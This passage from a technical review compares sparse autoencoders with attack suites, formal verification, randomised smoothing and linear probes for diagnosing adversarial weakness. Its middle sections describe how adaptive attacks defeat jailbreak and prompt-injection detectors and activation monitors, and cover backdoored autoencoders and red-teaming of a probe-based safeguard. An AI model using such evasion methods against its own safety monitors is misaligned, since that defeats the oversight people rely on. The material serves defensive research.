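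Adding a word can have a similar effect. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun with and without added adjectives. The noun typically lost 20–60% of its latents when adjectives were added, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. About 80% of these now had scores near zero at the noun rather than strongly negative ones, so their signal had faded below the threshold without being strongly opposed.

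Bolik and colleagues also found that overlap is a poor measure of meaning as people judge it. It was almost unrelated to human ratings of how typical an item is of its category, such as a robin or a penguin among birds, and it was no better than raw activations at grouping items into categories. The attacks had a real effect, since a drop in overlap to 20–30% is much larger than the drop from a synonym, but this doesn't mean the latents lost 70–80% of the text's meaning.

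The results for individual latents are more worrying, because a diagnosis usually depends on a few named latents. Adversarial changes switched off strongly active latents that had stayed on when words were replaced with synonyms, so small shifts near the activation threshold are an unlikely explanation. To find out whether the model had also stopped representing the property a latent tracks, researchers would need a probe for that property. A probe for harmful requests, for example, can't show whether the model still represents a particular verb.

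### Attackers who know about the detector

An attack escapes a detector whether it changes the activation or only the reading. A detector can also look reliable because nobody has tried to evade it. Suppose 10,000 altered images would fool a classifier and a detector flags 9,800 of them. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector and picks an image at random escapes detection 2% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for one of the 200 it misses. Tests with existing attacks, like those of SAEgis, measure how often those attacks produce the warning sign, but they don't show whether an attacker can avoid it.

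Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, demonstrated the problem with ten detectors of adversarial images. They considered attackers who didn't know a detector existed, attackers who knew how it was trained but had no access to the finished detector, and attackers who knew everything about it. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors when they had full knowledge. Five detectors provided no extra robustness, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker was fully informed, every attack succeeded, and the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 2.31.

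A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack may have been badly designed. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious attack on a detector often made it look much stronger than it was. This is a particular concern for sparse latents, since inactive ones give an attacker no gradient to follow.

Recent defences for language models have often failed against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were separate detectors, and an automated search with access to each detector's scores succeeded more than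 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while human participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These detectors did not use sparse latents, but many autoencoders are public, so an attacker could often know as much about a latent-based detector. Even without access to the target model, an attacker could try texts developed on another one. Li and colleagues' attacks still shifted the latents when transferred between models, though less strongly. An attacker could also publish a tampered autoencoder. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers one that changes a model's answers when a user inserts it into the model. The attacker also aims to keep the usual ways of editing latents working.

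### Detectors that use activations

Detectors based on raw activations are a closer comparison. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a linear probe for prompt injections in Qwen3-4B. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe caught every ordinary attack but only 48% of adaptive attacks, which were designed to evade it. A text classifier from the company Protect AI caught 62.5% of the ordinary attacks and 60% of the same adaptive ones. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked a Protect AI detector directly, they defeated it more than 90% of the time. Stability under an attack aimed at something else is therefore poor evidence of robustness, including for Li and colleagues' probes, which remained accurate while the attacks targeted latents.

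A detector may be easiest to evade when the change that makes a jailbreak work also weakens the signal the detector measures. HiddenDetect, another activation-based detector, measures how closely a prompt's activations match a refusal direction and flags close matches. A jailbreak that weakens the refusal signal therefore also makes the prompt less likely to be flagged. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack reduced HiddenDetect's detection rate to near zero. The attack produced harmful output undetected 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna.

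*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) presents attacks that defeat JBShield, an earlier defence, up to 53.4% of the time. It then introduces a replacement that takes 15 measurements of the refusal direction and flags any prompt whose pattern is unusual for a harmless request. An attacker has to suppress refusal while keeping that pattern normal, and the detector makes these two goals conflict. The strongest attack with full knowledge of the replacement succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is encouraging, but the detector's own developers ran the test, and JBShield's original tests had found no successful attacks at all.

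A monitor that raises an alarm when sparse harm or refusal latents are active would share HiddenDetect's weakness, because many jailbreaks make those latents less active. Checking whether the whole pattern of refusal latents is normal for a harmless request might be harder to evade. But this would still require knowing which latents matter, and in Gemma 3 4B, PAIR's successful rewrites did not suppress the latent that refusal depended on most.

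## How do sparse autoencoders compare with other ways of diagnosing vulnerability?

Diagnosing vulnerability can mean finding out whether an attacker can fool a network, how large an input change the network is guaranteed to withstand, which incoming inputs are suspicious, or what inside the network fails. Sparse autoencoders are mainly useful for the last question. Attack suites, certificates and linear probes usually answer the others more directly.

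### Testing a network with attacks

The obvious way to test whether an attacker can fool a network is to attack it. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack changes its answer on 40 of those. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed attack, is then at most 50%. A better attack might fool it on ten more, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is.

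PGD can be weak for technical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size and its usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it makes the other classes' probabilities so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The gradient of the loss then becomes zero as well, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein propose a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

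DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It is positive when the network's answer is wrong.

Their test, AutoAttack, runs two versions of PGD, one with each loss, and both shorten their steps when progress stalls. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack has no settings for developers to tune, so bad tuning can't weaken the test. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

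*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack that also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Average accuracy without attack (%) | Average accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Accuracy lost compared with ordinary training (points) |
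|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of images correctly without an attack and 75.3% under AutoAttack with the L-infinity budget, so it still gets about a quarter wrong under attack. This is a large improvement on the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017 against a weaker test.

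An attack suite does not explain why an attack works. It does supply the adversarial examples that any explanation has to account for.

### Proving that no attack exists

When an attack fails, another one might still succeed. Formal verification tries to rule this out for one image at a time. The researcher defines a counterexample, such as a version of the image that has been changed by no more than a set amount but gets a different answer from the network. A program then either finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

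The proof works by bounding the values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a network has one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The answer stays correct as long as the margin 1.5 − a − b is positive. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately only shows that the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove the answer correct. But a and b are never both positive. If the program splits the range at zero, b is 0 in one half and a is 0 in the other, so the margin is at least 0.5 in both halves and the answer is correct for every x the attacker can choose.

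The program can avoid the split by using straight-line bounds. Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the margin is again at least 0.5. In larger networks, such bounds leave a gap between the guaranteed margin and the true one, so the program still has to split. If n units can switch on or off within the budget, it may need to check up to 2ⁿ cases.

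α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, won the 2025 edition of an annual contest for these programs. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven programs. Each benchmark could take at most six hours in total, enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each. A correct result earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150, since a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

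Randomised smoothing scales better because it never looks inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, this works with any classifier. If the most common answer has probability p_A, above one half, the smoothed classifier gives that answer for every change with an L2 length below

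R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. The formula comes from the worst case, in which moving the image by a distance d lowers the probability of the answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). This probability stays above one half until d reaches R.

With σ = 0.5, an answer that appears on 90% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. At 99% the radius is 1.16, and at 60% it is only 0.13. The leaderboard's L-infinity budget allows each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values to change by 8/255. Changing all of them by that much produces an L2 length of 1.74, so the 90% certificate doesn't cover the budget.

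Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the method uses a cautious estimate from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the estimate at 99.9% confidence is 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. If 100,000 copies all agree, the estimate is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9. Large radii need many samples. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each took over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* reduces the GPU time by training a second network to predict the sampling results. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead approximates how the noise passes through the network, which makes certification nearly ten times as fast.

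A certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and ordinary networks perform poorly with the noise that smoothing adds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* includes results for an earlier method with an L1 budget, which limits the total change across all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3, which is enough to turn three pixel values from black to white. Without training on noisy images, it certified about 10% at every radius, no better than guessing among ten classes.

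### Gradient maps and synthesised inputs

A certificate gives no reason for a small radius. The cheapest clue is an input-gradient map, which plots the size of the gradient that FGSM follows:

map(pixel j) = |∂L/∂xⱼ|

If the gradient map is 3 at one pixel and 0.1 at another, a tiny change to the first raises the loss 30 times as much as the same change to the second. Computing the map takes one backward pass and no extra training.

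A gradient saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what the network detects there. Bright pixels on grass could mean that the network responds to the colour, the texture or the outline of an animal's legs. The map also describes only tiny changes to the input, and it goes blank for the same overconfident networks on which PGD fails. Adversarially trained networks tend to have clearer maps, so the maps are harder to read for networks without that training, which most need a diagnosis.

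Feature synthesis starts from the network instead of a dataset. It uses gradients to adjust an image or a patch until the network strongly predicts a chosen answer, while keeping the pattern recognisable to a person. It can therefore reveal a trigger that is absent from the test images. Latents can't do this alone, because an input has to activate a latent before anyone can see what the latent responds to.

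Casper and colleagues tested diagnostic tools in 2023 by planting twelve faults in an image classifier. Each fault made the classifier give a particular wrong answer when an image contained a certain patch, style or object. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could check whether a tool helped people find them. Sixteen methods that highlight important pixels often failed, even on images that contained the trigger. The researchers also tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new variants of the best one. Entrants in a 2024 competition set a new record on the same benchmark, but the organisers concluded that it was still hard to help people diagnose planted faults reliably.

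The planted-fault benchmark would be a good test for sparse autoencoders, because most diagnoses made with their latents can't be checked against a known answer. But a planted fault is in one respect easier to diagnose than a natural weakness, because it has a single trigger that somebody chose to be recognisable, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation may have no meaning that a person could name.

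### Latents against linear probes

Linear probes are the most direct alternative to latents, because both use the same activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. The latent probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers. They were compared with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

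Trying many autoencoders and reporting the one with the best test score makes latents look better than they are. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured whether adding latents to the candidate methods improved the test score. With plenty of balanced data, they chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

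The researchers had expected latents to help when the data were poor, because a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and sets in which one answer made up as little as 5% of the examples, but latents gave no average gain in either case. In a separate comparison with up to half of the labels flipped, latents did no better than logistic regression.

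The results for changed inputs matter more for vulnerability. On eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues altered the test data by translating it, changing the spelling of names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The latent probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the French translation because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Removing latents with irrelevant labels helped a little on two of the three tasks examined and hurt on the third, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

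An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the share on which latents outperformed raw activations rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they made a comparable improvement to the raw-activation method by using a probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

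Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more focused test in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some harmless examples contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as to repeat it in capital letters, so a probe that only recognised alarming words would misclassify them.

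Probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. The best single latent did not fit even the training data well. About 20 latents together fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the reconstruction error contained some of the relevant information.

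Smith and colleagues had expected a few latents to generalize to new jailbreaks better than a dense probe, but they found the opposite. Because of this result and similar failures elsewhere, the team made research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The SAEgis detector is a partial exception. Its latents generalized to new kinds of images better than raw activations did, but its developers did not compare it with a trained probe of this kind.

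### A probe in a working defence

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built around such a probe. The safeguard screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout each reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a second model also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

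The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In one example from the paper, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran a full classifier on everything.

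Two training details made a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They also gave more weight to tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, since a harmful conversation usually begins with harmless text. A probe using all layers missed about 1.4% of a fixed set of successful attacks, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

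People then made about 198,000 attempts to break the complete system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. This is much stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, but it applies to the probe and the second model together. It doesn't show how long the probe alone would withstand an attacker who could see its weights.

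### Finding unknown problems

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results come from using latents for the wrong task. In each failed comparison, the researcher chose a property first, then tried to detect it or steer with it. Latents are at a disadvantage there because they contain no more information about the input than the raw activations do, and usually less. However, a probe cannot find properties that nobody has thought to look for.

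A discovery is also easier to check than a detector. Suppose a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers. The researcher can test this by labeling the headlines by hand, so it matters less if the latent misses some protest headlines. Peng and colleagues cite a study that used latents this way to analyze the human ratings used to train chatbots and found that raters often preferred toxic replies.

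This distinction fits the evidence well, but sparse autoencoders should be compared with simpler methods for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a punctuation latent separated human from AI writing in one dataset, and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They later got the same clue by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it was most active. In the DeepMind study, the team used a question-mark latent to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the dense probes as well, and suspected that they could have found the flaw with simpler methods.

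Marks, the lead researcher on the gender experiment, acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. The task was therefore easier than it had seemed, which makes Marks less confident that sparse autoencoders would work on a subtler fault.

Marks also disputes what the probe comparisons measure. Even a dictionary that captured every feature perfectly might not produce probes that generalize better to new data, because a dense probe can already find a good direction. On this view, the comparisons test whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, and provide little evidence about whether the latents are correct. This is a fair objection to the sparse-probe comparisons, but it doesn't explain why a probe on the full reconstruction did worse.

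The gender experiment removed a known fault without the extra labels that an ordinary probe would need. This impresses Marks more than the prospect of discovering unknown problems, which Marks does not think accounts for most of the value. Another researcher doubted that such labels would often be unavailable in practice, because the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting them instead.

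By this argument, probes are better suited to detecting adversarial attacks, and sparse autoencoders to explaining them. Attacked and clean images are easy to produce and label, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. Nobody knows in advance which internal properties an attack changes, but a sparse autoencoder can help find them because it learns its dictionary of features without labels.

### The tools side by side

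| Tool | Question it answers | Access needed | Guarantee | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack suite | Can an attacker change the answer? | Mostly gradients | A success proves the weakness; a failure proves nothing | Up to thousands of runs per image | Stronger attacks; causes |
| Formal verification | Is this image safe within this budget? | All weights | Yes, if the proof finishes | Minutes or more per image; rises steeply with size | Large networks; other budgets |
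| Randomised smoothing | How far is this image safe? | Outputs only | Yes, with high probability, for the smoothed network | Up to 100,000 runs per image | The original network; large changes |
| Linear probe | Does this input have a known property? | Activations and labels | None | Almost nothing per input | Properties without labels |
| Input-gradient map | Which pixels matter most? | Gradients | None | One backward pass | What those pixels represent |
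| Feature synthesis | What pattern triggers a wrong answer? | Gradients | A working trigger proves the fault | Many gradient steps per pattern | Triggers that people can't recognise |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which internal features contribute? | Activations and a trained dictionary | None | High for training, low per input | Reconstruction error; missing latents; manipulated readings |

### One classifier, from attack to certificate

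Suppose a network sorts 32×32-pixel colour photographs of road signs into 40 classes. It classifies 96% of them correctly, but 24% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developers first check the attack. Square Attack fools the network less often than the attacks that use gradients, and a much larger budget brings accuracy down to zero. If Square Attack had fooled the network more often, the network's gradients would probably have been masked, and the developers would have needed a different attack before looking for causes.

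Next they sort the successful attacks by the wrong class the model predicted. Of 7,200 attacks, 3,100 made the model classify some other sign as "roadworks", far more than for any other class. The gradient maps for those images are brightest around the edge of the picture, outside the sign. These steps take very little work, and they now have a specific failure to explain when they search for latents.

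The developers now train a sparse autoencoder on a late layer. They compare each attacked image with its original and with a copy with random noise of the same size. They then use attribution to identify six latents that raise the score for "roadworks", all of which respond to diagonal stripes. On held-out attacked images, ablating all six together restores the right answer in 44% of the "roadworks" cases, compared with 7% for the best of 99 matched groups of latents.

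A possible reason is that many roadworks signs in the training photographs stand in front of striped barriers. To test this without relying on the latents, the developers paste striped or plain barriers behind other signs, without running an attack. The network classifies 18% of the signs with striped barriers as roadworks signs, compared with 1% of those with plain barriers. If the developers want to keep monitoring for stripes, they can label some pictures and train a linear probe, which takes less compute to run than the autoencoder.

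They then add photographs of other signs in front of striped barriers and retrain the network, which almost eliminates the errors on pasted barriers. But when they rerun AutoAttack on the retrained network, robust accuracy has risen only from 24% to 29%, because the attacks now make the network mistake signs for other classes. The stripes explained why so many attacks ended in "roadworks", but most of the vulnerability had other causes. Testing the retrained network on the old adversarial images would have hidden this, since those images exploited the stripes. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy more, to 61%, but lowers ordinary accuracy to 90%.

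Certification comes last because any further training would invalidate the certificates. The developers train the network on noisy images and smooth it with σ = 0.5. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of up to 4/255 to each value has an L2 length of at most 0.87. An image is therefore safe against the whole L-infinity budget if the network gives the same answer with a probability of at least 0.96 under the noise. For photographs 224 pixels square, the same budget allows changes with an L2 length of up to 6.1, far more than 100,000 samples could certify at this noise level.

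The smoothed network gives a correct and certified answer on 48% of the test images. Under an attack designed for it, the network is still correct on 63%. Its true robust accuracy on those images is therefore between 48% and 63%, apart from the small chance of error in the sampling.
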